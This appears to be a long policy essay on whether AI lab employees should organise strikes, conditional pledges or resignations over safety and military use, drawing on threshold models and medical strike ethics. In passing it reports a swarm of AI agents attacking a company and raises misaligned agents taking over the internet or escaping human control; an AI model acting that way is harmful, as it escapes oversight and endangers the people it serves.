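Whether the drive will spread is uncertain. One of these employees, speaking as an outsider, thought that people at Anthropic were unusually devoted to their chief executive, Dario Amodei, but said that some there were starting to favour organising, partly for fear that changes in corporate governance would centralise power. A participant in *Unions for AI safety?* said that workers often act over dangers to themselves but much less often over harms to others, such as pollution. The DeepMind drive is a partial counterexample, since its members are mostly worried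 about people in Gaza and other places far from London. The participant also warned that companies might stop hiring safety-minded people if they came to associate them with slowing the company down.

Even complete success at DeepMind would bind only Google, and the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI or xAI. Lovely replies that those companies' staff have leverage too, and that people follow examples. But following an example takes time, and whoever goes first still risks stopping alone.

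### How a conditional pledge would work

The conditional pledge proposed in May 2026 is meant to remove that risk. It has four steps:

1. **Survey.** Organisers ask lab employees under what conditions they would stop work and what holds them back. Earlier surveys asked mostly how dangerous people think AI is. Because honest answers could cost people their jobs, the organisers would probably need a university or similar partner to review the ethics of the survey.
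2. **Sign-up.** Employees of the seven labs named in the proposal sign confidentially on a website that checks where they work. The site publishes a running count for each lab but hides the labs' names, so that visitors might see 27 signers at "Org. A" and 98 at "Org. B". People can withdraw, and should do so if they change employer.
3. **Trigger.** The pledge binds nobody until N people at every lab have signed.
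4. **Stoppage.** The signers then stop making models more capable for at least K months. They hope to slow the race, draw public attention to the danger and give governments time to act.

N and K are difficult to choose. A large N reassures signers that others will join them, but makes it less likely that every lab will reach it. A short K is easier to promise, but managers could treat a one-month stoppage much like a holiday season.

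The pledge addresses a problem that the sociologist Mark Granovetter described in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He supposed that each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must join before she will. His example was a riot, but a strike works the same way. If 100 researchers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 stops work alone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are on strike.

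If the researcher with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, and everyone else stayed the same, the person with threshold 0 would still stop work but nobody would join them. The two groups of researchers hold almost identical views, yet an observer would probably conclude, quite wrongly, that the second group had one troublemaker and 99 contented employees.

In Granovetter's model, if *r* people have joined so far, *F(r)* will have joined by the next step, where *F(r)* is the number of people whose threshold is *r* or lower. The strike stops growing when *F(r)* = *r*. In the original group this happens only at 100. In the altered group it happens at 1 and again at 100, so a strike by everyone would hold if it began, but a strike that grows step by step stops after the first person.

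A confidential pledge with a common trigger can get it past that point. Suppose the pledge takes effect at 50 signatures, and each researcher signs if she would be willing to stop work with 49 others. In both groups, 50 people have thresholds of 49 or lower, so they sign and stop work together. The person with threshold 50 sees them stop and joins, and the rest follow. The table compares the results and includes a third group, in which the person with threshold 49 has threshold 51 instead.

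| Thresholds in the group | Strikers if people join openly, one by one | Strikers with a pledge triggered at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99, one person at each | 100 | 100 |
| The same, but threshold 1 becomes 2 | 1 | 100 |
| The same, but threshold 49 becomes 51 | 49 | 0 |

A pledge can also do worse than an open strike, as in the third group. Only 49 people sign, so the pledge never takes effect, whereas an open strike would have reached 49. But a failed pledge does much less harm to the people who joined it. In the second group's open strike, one person stops work alone and may well lose her job. If a pledge is stuck at 49, everyone is still employed, managers do not know who signed, and the organisers can look for one more signature.

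Real researchers are harder to organise than the crowd in Granovetter's model. Many would not join no matter how many people did, and others care more about who stops work, and at which labs, than about how many stop.

Confidentiality also has limits. The website must check that signers work at a lab, or pranksters and company loyalists could distort the count. A message to a work email address would do this, but the employer may be able to read it, and according to the proposal itself, no method is free of risk. Encryption could help protect against a leak from the organisers. Callisto, an American non-profit, keeps reports of sexual assault encrypted and acts on them only when two people name the same perpetrator. A similar system could keep signers' names encrypted until the trigger.

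The hardest moment comes after the trigger is met, when 50 people at each lab have to stop work in public. Some will have signed because signing required nothing of them at the time, and some sincere signers would hesitate for fear of losing their visas or unvested shares. If the names stay secret, nobody can tell who has broken the promise. Publishing them would put pressure on signers to keep their word, but it would also let managers see who had signed. Organisers could reduce this problem by showing the names only to other signers, and only once the trigger is met.

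According to the proposal, a pledge would help even if it failed, because a low count would show that researchers are reluctant to act and that governments should not leave the industry to regulate itself. But managers would offer the simpler explanation that their staff do not think the work is dangerous. A public count is therefore risky for the organisers, and the initial survey is valuable partly because it would let them drop the pledge before publishing an embarrassing number.

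### Choosing a red line

A pledge can take effect when a specified event happens, not only when enough people have signed. Another forum proposal, written for safety-minded employees in the United States, begins with a researcher who joins a lab because of its promises. She tells her manager that she will quit if the company starts racing to build more powerful AI, and he nods. Some months later, it does. Quitting would change nothing, but her next threat won't seem credible if she stays.

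As a remedy, the proposal would have many employees sign a single contract promising to resign if the company crosses stated red lines. Everyone would sign the same text, because an employer can ignore a hundred slightly different promises. A third party would keep the names secret but tell the company how many people had signed, so that before crossing a line, managers would know how many employees they could lose.

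The wording of a threat to resign matters a great deal. Threatening to leave if the company starts "racing" is too vague, since every lab can say it is only keeping up. A threat to resign if the company releases a frontier model without first publishing its safety tests is much clearer, although it covers less of what the researcher feared. The condition also has to be serious enough for the threat to be believable. Few people would give up millions of dollars in shares because a model behaved badly in one test. But if the condition is a disaster that has already begun, resigning is too late to help.

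An employer who knows the text can also do no more than it strictly requires. A company that has to publish safety tests can publish two pages of them. The promise that DeepMind staff want back has a similar gap. According to *The Guardian*, as quoted by Lovely, they want Google to rule out any technology "whose primary purpose is to cause harm or injury to people". That isn't Gemini's primary purpose, so Google could keep the promise and still sell Gemini to an army that uses it to choose targets. The demand to end military use closes the gap, but it is the demand Google is least likely to accept.

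Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon early in 2026 shows why the exact wording of a red line matters. American agencies may legally buy private data about citizens and analyse it with AI, so a ban on unlawful surveillance would not have stopped them. Lovely quotes a leaked memo in which Amodei told staff that the department had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase, about "analysis of bulk acquired data", which described exactly what the company feared. Staff who write a red line should look for wording that names a specific act and that the other side would make concessions to remove.

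Someone also has to decide whether the company has crossed the line. The contract could leave this to the third party, but according to the proposal, that may only move the problem. An outsider would need confidential information, and an employee who supplied it could be dismissed for leaking. A judge chosen by the company is no better if the company can stop the judge from acting, as DeepMind's founders found when their ethics board never held a second meeting. The signers could instead vote in a secret ballot, with perhaps two-thirds needed to declare a breach. They know the facts, but they would be voting on whether to give up their jobs, which gives them a strong reason to find no breach.

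These problems are smaller when the red line is a public event, such as the announcement of a military contract. Red lines are harder to set for people who fear loss of control, because the most worrying steps, such as letting AI systems direct research with little human review, happen gradually and in private. They could ask the company to report regularly on how much of its research AI systems direct, and treat a missed report as the breach.

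## The case against organised refusal

A red line protects people only if staff will leave or stop work when the company crosses it. Some critics think refusing work in this way would make AI more dangerous, because the people who left would be the ones most likely to object to a reckless decision. Others think engineers have no right to the power that refusal would give them, or doubt that they would use it for safety.

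### Losing the people who object

Suppose 100 of a lab's 1,000 researchers worry seriously about losing control of AI. Fifty of them resign in protest, and the lab replaces them with 50 people, only five of whom share the worry. The lab now has 55 worried researchers instead of 100. Its research has barely slowed, but managers who want to rush a release will face about half as much opposition. A participant in one forum debate guessed that shaming researchers into leaving would slow AI by one per cent and reduce the field's awareness of risk by ten per cent, though nobody has measured either effect.

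Scott Alexander argues against organised refusal in *Against SURA*, the post that began the autumn dispute. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he describes the view he opposes, which is that worried staff should quit "regardless of whether they're in capabilities or alignment roles", and even if they think their company is morally better than its competitors. He also urged lab employees to unionise, so he does not object to organising itself, but he does not want the careful labs to lose their careful people.

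Some career advisers have reasoned in a similar way. 80,000 Hours, a charity that helps people choose careers with a large social benefit, has listed jobs at frontier labs on its job board. Critics complained that some of these jobs, such as IT support and product engineering, mainly helped the labs grow.

How much a worried employee can do from inside depends on the job. Carlsmith (2026), an Anthropic employee, speaks only for himself in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He thinks safe development requires progress in safety methods, good estimates of risk, and the ability to hold back more powerful models when necessary. A safety researcher can contribute to the first two by doing her job well, but holding back a model usually requires managers to agree.

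There is some evidence that managers listen to staff who stay. The July 2026 staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, said that society might need "the option to buy time". According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Two months later Anthropic's chief executive borrowed its title for *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which linked to the letter's website and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. Anthropic has since given outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. It has also offered to delay one training run by six weeks and, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

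These concessions are real but small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. It is also unclear how much credit the letter deserves. Amodei said he was convinced because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His essay appeared within a week of Coxon's resignation, so people who favour leaving can also claim some of the credit.

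A senior post does not guarantee lasting influence. CNN (2026) reports that OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, after she opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. The company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denied, and said the firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The case doesn't establish whether she was fired for her opposition.

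A company may also change the people who stay to reform it. They spend every day with colleagues who think the work is worthwhile, and they earn more the longer they agree. A contributor to one forum discussion suspected that almost everyone believes they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everyone.

Even successful safety work can speed up the race. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. Researchers promoted it as a safety technique, and it helped turn language models into popular products. Its defenders answer that nobody can learn to align powerful AI without working closely on it, so a researcher who avoids every contribution to capabilities will contribute little to safety.

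One OpenAI researcher wrote on a forum that he had decided before his first day not to work on anything harmful, including capability research, and had since turned down many chances to improve this technique. He thought his experience was unusual, because his first manager was relaxed and he already had a reputation in the field. Other forum users recommend this kind of refusal as an alternative for people who are thinking of quitting, because they think a company would be embarrassed to fire someone for it. Sceptics expect a rich company to give the refuser an unimportant job instead and wait. They add that it is harder for the public to check what an employee has declined to do than to see a resignation.

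Safety researchers have good reason to hesitate before a mass resignation, because the lab could lose its careful people. This objection is much weaker against a research strike, since strikers stay at the lab and can still object to a bad decision. It also does little to justify doing capability research, because a worried researcher who improves the next model has to exert enough influence elsewhere to make up for it.

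Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, unintentionally gives another reason to think that refusing to work for a company can influence it. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. A company that pays attention to candidates who decline its offers would be unlikely to ignore employees who quit for the same reason.

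### Rivals who keep going

Critics also fear that refusal could do harm if it did slow a lab down. Alexander divides the possible strategies into Plan A, a global pause, and Plan C, which covers everything else. Under Plan C, the companies that care most about alignment stay ahead of the others. When AI is about to become truly dangerous, they pause together and use their lead to make it safe, then release it just before the less careful companies catch up. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander prefers Plan A but doubts it will happen, and thinks that stopping alone would ruin Plan C and also make Plan A less likely.

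Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that a pause now would waste a careful lab's lead, because he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If a lab is six months ahead and stops for six months today, it will have no lead left when the dangerous models arrive. The lead matters, in his view, because monitoring a model closely or delaying its release costs money, and only a company with a lead can afford it. Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

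Amodei is much less relaxed about the next few years. He worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the whole internet. He also thinks today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from studying them. If he is right, the careful labs should use some of their lead now to study these models. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

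Lifland replies that the United States' lead over China is too short to be of much use. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead, so the two countries would probably need an agreement anyway. He would pause American research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume research only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

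Irving proposes something similar for a single company, which would start training again if its pause did not lead others to pause. It would lose some months of progress but could stay in the race. But its managers would have to decide whether rivals were really following, and companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence. Strikers could avoid part of this problem by fixing the length of the strike in advance. A fixed term would also help with Decker's complaint that a pause until alignment is solved would never end, because nobody could prove it.

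Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objects to Plan C on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He argues that it amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalist race, even though its supporters sound more thoughtful, because both groups believe they are the good guys and must build powerful AI before the bad guys do. Buterin appeals to a principle from Alexander's own earlier writing, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Nearly every lab trusts itself, so if every lab that did so raced, nearly all of them would be racing.

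Alexander answered that he had never ruled out bargaining. He wants a global pause first and a pause among the careful companies second, but he doesn't think a side that can't get a bargain should surrender. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his reply, in which he says he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, even though war is evil. Pace prefers to compare a careful lab to a hypothetical private militia that arms itself to overthrow the Mexican government before drug cartels can, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace doubts that the government should reward the militia for having better intentions than the cartels.

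The two analogies differ on whether the careful side endangers everyone else. Ukraine's weapons would not kill everyone if they malfunctioned, but a careful lab's AI might. Still, Alexander would be right to prefer the careful lab if its AI were much safer and its efforts did not make other labs more reckless.

Whether a careful lab reduces the risk of catastrophe by dropping out depends on how its rival responds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI from the careful lab carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, AI from the rival carries a 20 per cent risk, and each lab is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk is 15 per cent. If the careful lab drops out and the rival continues as before, the risk rises to 20 per cent. If the rival instead feels able to take more time, and this reduces its risk to 12 per cent, the overall risk is lower than if the careful lab had stayed. Nobody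 knows how much of a rival's recklessness comes from competition, so both supporters and opponents of refusal can use this kind of calculation.

The objection that refusal helps rivals is also hard to combine with the objection that it costs the lab its careful people. Refusers whom the lab can replace within weeks won't hand the lead to anyone by stopping work. If their absence would hand the lead to China, they are very hard to replace and could probably win a good deal by threatening to stop. A critic can consistently raise the loss of careful people against small walkouts and the advantage to rivals against large ones, but can't count both at full strength against the same walkout.

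A pledge covering every lab is the obvious way to avoid giving rivals an advantage, provided that Chinese staff can join. If they can't, the objection that refusal helps rivals is still a serious one against a long stoppage in the United States and Britain, but a very weak one against ten people resigning to warn the public. Mowshowitz agrees that extreme forms of stopping unilaterally could damage Plan C, but he expects reasonable forms to help it on balance, though he says he is unsure.

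### Who should decide

In its dispute with Anthropic over red lines, the Pentagon insisted that AI companies let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". Defence officials said they did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or to deploy autonomous weapons quickly, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. They mainly objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI for national security. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, said Amodei had a "God complex". Defence officials also worried that Anthropic might question a use of its model at a critical moment, which the company denied.

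There is a serious argument about democracy behind the insult. Voters can remove a government that uses AI badly, but they can't remove Amodei, and they wouldn't know which researchers had signed a confidential pledge. People who welcome a refusal to help the Pentagon might object if engineers with different politics refused to help a public health agency or an ally under attack.

Some critics of the labs make a similar complaint about their leaders. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski (2026), a co-founder of the software company Databricks, discusses how Anthropic changed a model's behaviour without telling users, then reversed the change after researchers protested. He objects less to the decision than to the company's belief that it was entitled to make it. He accepts that many lab leaders are thoughtful people but warns that "good intentions are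 not a governance system", which is also true of their staff's good intentions.

Defenders of refusal reply that declining to do a job is different from forbidding it. An engineer who won't work on a military contract leaves the government free to hire someone else, buy from another company or change the law. An elected government may decide what its army does, but in peacetime most democracies do not force anyone to help. This is a good reply when other people can do the work, but if nobody else can, a refusal may have the same effect as a veto.

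Two anaesthetists agreed to attend the execution of Michael Morales in California in February 2006, after a court required the state to change how it carried out lethal injections. They withdrew on ethical grounds hours beforehand, and the state had to postpone the execution. Each doctor had refused only to take part, and was surely entitled to do so. California has executed nobody since, but later lawsuits and a governor's moratorium had much more to do with that than the two doctors did.

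AI researchers may be scarce enough to have a similar effect on new models. An essay from Brookings, the Washington think tank, quoted a technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and added that the number had since grown. If most of those people refused together, they could come close to having a veto over the next generation of AI.

Researchers usually have less power over a military contract, because the model already exists and more people know how to run it. The Pentagon could also turn to xAI, which had accepted its terms. But Axios reported that officials' other options were limited because xAI's model, Grok, was not considered a full substitute for Claude. Altman then told OpenAI staff that he shared Anthropic's red lines, while still looking for a deal. If OpenAI and Google had both held to those limits, the Pentagon would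 have found it much harder to replace Anthropic.

Staff at one company can easily defend a refusal as a private choice, but the government can turn to another company. If staff at every company refuse, the government may have no one else to turn to, and the staff can no longer defend their refusal as only a matter of private conscience. They also have to justify using their power over a public decision. Medical ethics has tests for strikes by people whose skills the public can't do without, and some of these may also suit AI researchers.

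Such a refusal would be easier to justify if it were public and its demand left the final choice to voters and legislators. They can't respond to a research strike they don't know about. Researchers who stop work until Congress has debated and voted on the use of AI in autonomous weapons are asking for a democratic decision. If they then refuse to return because they dislike the result, they are trying to overrule that decision, although each of them may still resign.

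The democratic objection is weaker when staff want to slow AI development in general. No American law tells a lab how quickly to improve its models, so researchers who refuse to go faster are overruling their managers, not the voters. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) answers "Not Dario Amodei" and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Amodei agrees that society must have a say in how people use AI. Until legislators set a pace, some private group will, and executives do not seem to have a better democratic claim to do so than their employees.

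### What organised staff would want

Staff who gain power over a lab may not use it to make the lab more careful. When OpenAI's employees threatened to leave en masse in 2023, they wanted their chief executive back. Many employees also own shares, which gives them a reason to oppose a long pause. Someone with shares worth $5 million would lose $500,000 if a pause reduced the company's value by a tenth.

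An upcoming sale of shares to the public can make this worse. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing for one in September, after two consecutive profitable quarters. Employees who expect to sell their shares within a year have good reason to avoid a public dispute until they sell. But employees who own shares do not always gain from speed. Karpf also says that Anthropic was winning the race, and the staff of a leading company might benefit from a slowdown that kept every rival in its place.

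Staff may also worry less about AI than their managers do. Samuel Marks of Anthropic said that more senior employees there were more worried about AI, and according to Karpf, Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal to slow down. If this pattern is general, giving ordinary employees more power could make a lab less cautious about losing control of AI. But this evidence is weak, because Marks was describing one company and an executive risks little by praising a slowdown that has not yet begun.

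The July letter suggests that many employees do care about safety. It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it, and more than 1,300 by September, according to Fortune. But the frontier labs employ many thousands of people, so most had not signed. The signatories said that every company was under intense competitive pressure not to act alone, and they asked only for the option to slow down. Signing a letter that one's employer endorses is weak evidence that one would give up money for safety.

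Worried staff can partly avoid this problem by organising only people who agree with them. A conditional pledge binds only its signers, so 50 researchers with rare skills could use one without persuading the other 950. A recognised union, by contrast, bargains for everyone in the unit, and its demands may follow the majority of its members. If 300 of 1,000 want a slower pace and 700 would prefer larger share awards, the union will probably ask for the shares. Managers could then tell the 300 that their colleagues disagree.

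The staff letter against Google's Pentagon deal suggests that the staff who have spoken up about military work are stricter about it than their managers. A union at Google would probably make the company more careful about its customers, but might not slow its research. Anyone who mainly fears losing control of AI should find out what her colleagues want before helping to build an organisation that will speak for all of them.

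## When medical ethics permits a strike

Doctors and nurses have argued for at least fifty years about when people whose skills the public depends on may stop work. In *The justification for strike action in healthcare*, Essex and Weldon (2022) selected the 23 papers with the most substantial arguments, written between 1975 and 2016, and found little agreement. The debate is still useful to AI researchers because doctors have had to work out what strikers owe to the people a strike might hurt.

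For comparison, suppose a frontier lab is about to start training a more powerful model. Of its 500 capability researchers, 200 refuse to start the run until outside experts have finished a safety review, which they expect to take ten weeks. The 200 carry on with their other work, and the existing models keep running.

### The duty to present patients

The usual objection to a doctors' strike is that doctors owe care to the patients they already have. Shimon Glick, an Israeli physician, put health workers in a "special class" because they deal with human lives and freely accepted a commitment to the people they serve. He compared striking doctors to airline pilots who threaten to parachute out and leave their passengers in mid-air. Glick (1986), in *Health workers' strikes*, extended the objection to every strike that endangers life, whatever the profession.

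*Physicians' Strikes* (2022) objects that public-sector strikers take a service away from citizens to put pressure on employers. It appeals to Kant, who thought that nobody should use another person merely as a means. It also compares such strikes to holding Lebanese prisoners as bargaining chips for captured Israeli soldiers, which an Israeli court ruled the state could not do because the prisoners had no part in the capture.

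Brunning (2023), in *Revisiting the comparison between healthcare strikes and just war*, replies that most strikers intend to hurt their employers by denying them labour. They foresee some harm to patients but do not aim at it. This is not wholly convincing for a public hospital, which may lose no income when it cancels operations, so a strike would put little pressure on the government if nobody minded the cancellations. The reply is much more convincing for the 200 researchers, because their refusal delays the company relative to its rivals and would do so just as much if no customer noticed.

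The British philosopher Bob Brecher denied in 1985 that health workers have any special obligation not to strike. He argued that a striker whose absence leads to a death has no moral case to answer unless human life always overrides every other value. Few people give life that much weight. Governments refuse to buy some life-saving drugs because they cost too much, for example, and hardly anyone calls the officials killers. Brecher also blamed the opponents of strikes for needless deaths, because a bad health service harms patients even when nobody strikes.

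Erich Loewy, whose paper Essex and Weldon also review, pointed out that uncollected rubbish and untreated sewage are as dangerous as untreated pneumonia. If doctors' strikes should be banned to protect health, strikes by refuse collectors should be too.

Brecher goes too far, because a surgeon who has told a patient to come in tomorrow owes her more than a passer-by does. Essex and Weldon take a position between Brecher's and Glick's. They argue that health workers should put patients first, but that this duty has never been absolute, and that a doctor may owe more to someone in intensive care than to someone awaiting a routine appointment. An absolute duty would oblige anyone who qualified as a doctor to work under any conditions, for any number of patients. Chima (2013), in *Global medicine*, reports the argument that denying any workers the right to strike is like enslaving them, which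 seems exaggerated where they are free to resign.

According to Essex and Weldon's account of *On the Picket Line* (1978), the American philosopher Norman Daniels thought that the justice of doctors' goals mattered far more than their "right" to bargain for them. He could accept a strike that posed no serious risk to patients. But he would find it hard to justify one unless a significant part of its demands directly concerned better care and every other way of winning them would burden patients more.

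On Daniels's view, doctors may consider patients they have not met yet. In a 1975 debate, Robert Veatch argued that the long-term interests of other patients, or of people who have no doctor, sometimes justify a short-term compromise. Hospitals accept such compromises when they close a ward to renovate it. His opponent, J. David Bleich, answered that immediate needs create immediate obligations and that anticipated needs do not.

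The 200 researchers have no patients, and their strike stops no existing service. The delay harms those whom the next model might have helped, perhaps by finding a new drug, but by Bleich's reasoning such distant needs create no compelling duty to start the training run on time. His reasoning also weakens the strikers' case, since a catastrophe caused by a future model is an anticipated harm too. But they only have to show that refusing is permissible, which is easier than showing that it is obligatory.

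The duty of care would matter again if maintenance engineers walked out at a company whose model helps a hospital read scans. They would be much closer to Glick's pilots, and would need to arrange emergency cover before leaving.

### What the medical associations allow

The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, accepts that doctors may strike. Its *Statement on the Ethical Implications of Collective Action by Physicians* (2012, reaffirmed 2022) tells doctors to try demonstrations, lobbying, publicity and negotiation first, whenever possible. Doctors who take collective action keep all their duties to patients. Their association should ensure that emergency and essential care continues throughout a strike, and keep the public informed about the demands and any limits on care. During the South Korean walkout, the WMA "categorically" affirmed that doctors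 may strike, according to Medigate News.

The American Medical Association (AMA) is much stricter. Under its code of ethics, strikes "should not be used as a bargaining tactic". In rare circumstances, doctors may briefly limit their own availability to draw attention to changes that patients need. Under the code, doctors also should not form unions with workers who don't share doctors' overriding commitment to patients, or pressure colleagues into taking part.

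The AMA has been considering a softer rule. A proposal in its *Governing Council Report A* (2026) would let doctors consider disruptive action if milder methods had failed, the action did not compromise care, and its main purpose was to improve care. Doctors who kept treating patients but refused to fill in billing forms might qualify. Under the proposal, doctors should still avoid strikes. In June 2026 the AMA's *Reference Committee on Ethics and Bylaws* (2026) recommended referring the text for more work instead of adopting it, and after that month's meeting the Minnesota Medical Association (MMA) reported that the guidance was still unfinished.

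Refusing to start a training run is more like the billing protest than a hospital walkout, because it disrupts the employer's plans but has little effect on the service's users. A rule as cautious as the AMA's proposal might therefore allow it.

Researchers should also adopt the rule against pressuring colleagues. The other 300 capability researchers may sincerely think the review is unnecessary. If some of them joined the strike for fear of being shunned, managers and the public couldn't tell how many people at the lab really thought the run was dangerous.

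### Six criteria from just-war theory

Mpho Selemogo, a public health doctor in Botswana, proposed the best-known test for a doctors' strike in 2014. He adapted it from just-war theory, the branch of ethics that asks when a state may go to war. He reasoned that strikes and wars are both confrontations meant to make the other side yield, and that both can hurt people who have no part in the dispute. Doctors and soldiers also share a duty to protect life. His test starts from a presumption against striking, much as just-war theory presumes in favour of peace, and doctors may strike only if they meet all six of his criteria.

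| Criterion | What Selemogo asks of doctors | How it applies to the 200 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause and right intention | A real and certain danger to public health; no greed, revenge or hatred | Carries over, except that the danger is uncertain |
| Proportionality | No disproportionate harm to patients; emergency care continues | Changes, because there are no patients, and turns on the odds of catastrophe |
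| Reasonable hope of success | Good reason to expect that the strike will achieve its aim | Carries over for winning the review; whether the review makes anyone safer is disputed |
| Last resort | Less disruptive methods have failed | Carries over, but with a deadline |
| Legitimate authority | A representative union or medical association approves | Changes, because such a body rarely exists |
| Formal declaration | A public announcement of the strike and the reasons for it | Carries over |

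### Just cause, and why pay is different

Selemogo accepts a strike over pay only if pay is so low that it endangers public health. He gives Israel in 1983 as an example. To earn as much as a nurse or an X-ray technician, doctors there often had to add six to eight night shifts a month to a 45-hour week, and exhausted doctors give worse care. In Malta, low pay drove away new graduates and teaching staff until the medical school lost its international recognition.

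Many writers judge a strike for patients more kindly than a strike for pay because of who bears the risk. In a pay strike, patients wait longer for treatment so that doctors can earn more. In a strike for safer staffing, patients still bear the risk, but they or other patients stand to gain. In the University Record's *Collective action OK for doctors, but only if goals help patients, too*, Susan Goold, a professor of internal medicine, says that the goal of collective action must be completely consistent with doctors' commitment to patients, and that even a strike could be justified if circumstances were bad enough.

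*Are physicians' strikes ever morally justifiable?* rejects strikes altogether, and suggests that doctors who strike over unjust treatment are as unjust to their patients as the government is to them. This is a reasonable complaint about well-paid doctors who cancel urgent operations, but much less persuasive when workers can barely live on their wages. Essex (2023), in *A deliberative framework to assess the justifiability of strike action in healthcare*, objects that Selemogo's criterion seems to rule out strikes over pay even in Zimbabwe, where some health workers have earned about $30 a month. Brunning adds that self-interest is not the same as selfishness, since a nurse may want a rise to look after his children or ageing parents.

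The 200 researchers are not asking for money, so this dispute does not apply to them. But a strike on other people's behalf raises different questions. Brunning compares it to humanitarian intervention, in which one country sends troops to protect the people of another. It then matters whether the people being helped want the help, whether they could defend themselves, and whether somebody else has a duty to act first. If patients were content with their care, for example, a strike to improve it could be paternalistic.

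Nobody has asked the public whether it wants these researchers to protect it, and a government that has had no chance to act could call the strike premature. The researchers can fairly reply that outsiders cannot judge a danger they know nothing about, and that they would learn more from a review. The researchers can also claim self-defense, since an AI system that escaped human control would threaten them too. Colleagues who object to selling a model to an army can rarely claim this, so Brunning's questions are harder for them to answer.

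Selemogo's requirement of a "real and certain danger" is harder to meet. A doctor can point to a ward with too few nurses, but the danger from a model that has not yet been trained is a forecast, and experts disagree enormously about it. Taken literally, "certain" would rule out almost every strike over loss of control. But just-war theory itself often permits self-defence against an attack that has not yet come, as Brunning notes, and Essex would allow a strike to prevent a future threat to health. It seems more sensible to require good evidence of a serious danger than to require certainty.

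The strikers' demand also affects how much evidence they need. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at one per cent and another who puts it at twenty can both want an outside review, because it might show which estimate is closer. If the 200 demanded that the company never train the model, they would have to defend a particular estimate.

Right intention covers behaviour during the strike as well as the motive for starting it. Selemogo thinks strikers should keep negotiating and should not add demands after they stop work. The researchers would fail this test if they asked for larger share awards in the fifth week, or refused to start the run after a thorough review found nothing wrong. Managers could cheat too, by hiring a friendly reviewer who finished in two days. Both sides would benefit from agreeing in writing, before the strike starts, who the reviewers are and what they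 must examine.

People seldom act from one motive, and some of the 200 may enjoy having power over their managers. Brunning doubts that this matters much, because he thinks a just cause stays just whatever a leader privately intends.

### Proportionality without patients

Doctors usually meet the proportionality test by keeping emergency care going. During the Israeli strike of 1983, which lasted more than four months, emergency care continued and strikers opened alternative clinics. Sceptics doubt that anyone can cleanly separate urgent care from the rest, and one critic called emergency cover "a very nebulous concept". But observers can still count cancelled operations and deaths. *UK Health Workers’ Experiences of Striking and Not Striking* reports that researchers have found no clear association between strikes and higher mortality.

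For AI researchers, emergency cover would mean that someone still repairs security flaws, monitors existing models and responds when one goes wrong. The 200 can easily promise this because they are refusing only one task. Most of the direct cost of a ten-week delay falls on the company and its shareholders. Brunning argues that people who helped to cause a problem may have to bear more of the harm from a strike against it. Investors who pressed for speed fit that description, while hospital patients usually do not.

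The difficulty comes when one tries to set the public's losses against its gains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new model would save 5,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research. A delay of ten weeks would then cost about 960 lives. Let *p* be the chance that the run contains a fault that would kill everyone, and suppose the review has one chance in ten of catching such a fault in time. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

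*p* × 0.1 × 8 billion.

This exceeds 960 whenever *p* is above about one in 830,000. Nearly everyone who worries about AI thinks the danger is far greater than that, so the strike seems to pass easily.

It passes too easily, because the same sum would justify a second review after the first, and a third, as long as each had one chance in ten of catching a fault. The sum can also count against the strikers. If the delay raises the chance that a less careful rival finishes first and kills everyone by more than *p*/10, that outweighs all the good the review does. Nobody can measure *p* or the delay's effect on the rival.

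A doctor deciding whether to close a clinic for a day rarely faces this problem, because the possible harms are smaller and better known. Researchers could use a more modest test and ask whether the strike is longer or broader than its purpose requires. A refusal that covers one training run and ends with the review does well on this test, while an indefinite refusal of all capability research does badly unless the people refusing can defend a high estimate of the danger.

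### Hope of success and last resort

Selemogo argues that doctors should not disrupt care for a hopeless cause. His example is a strike in Botswana, where doctors demanded a 16 per cent pay rise during a recession, when the government was suspending major projects and had frozen hiring. He thought the demand had no reasonable prospect of success, even if it was fair.

Brunning finds this criterion strange. A person attacked by someone much stronger does nothing wrong by fighting back, however poor the odds. The criterion could also forbid strikes by weak groups, who may need them most, and a government could make any strike unjustified by announcing that it would never give way. Essex adds that a strike, such as one over climate change, can be worth holding for what it communicates.

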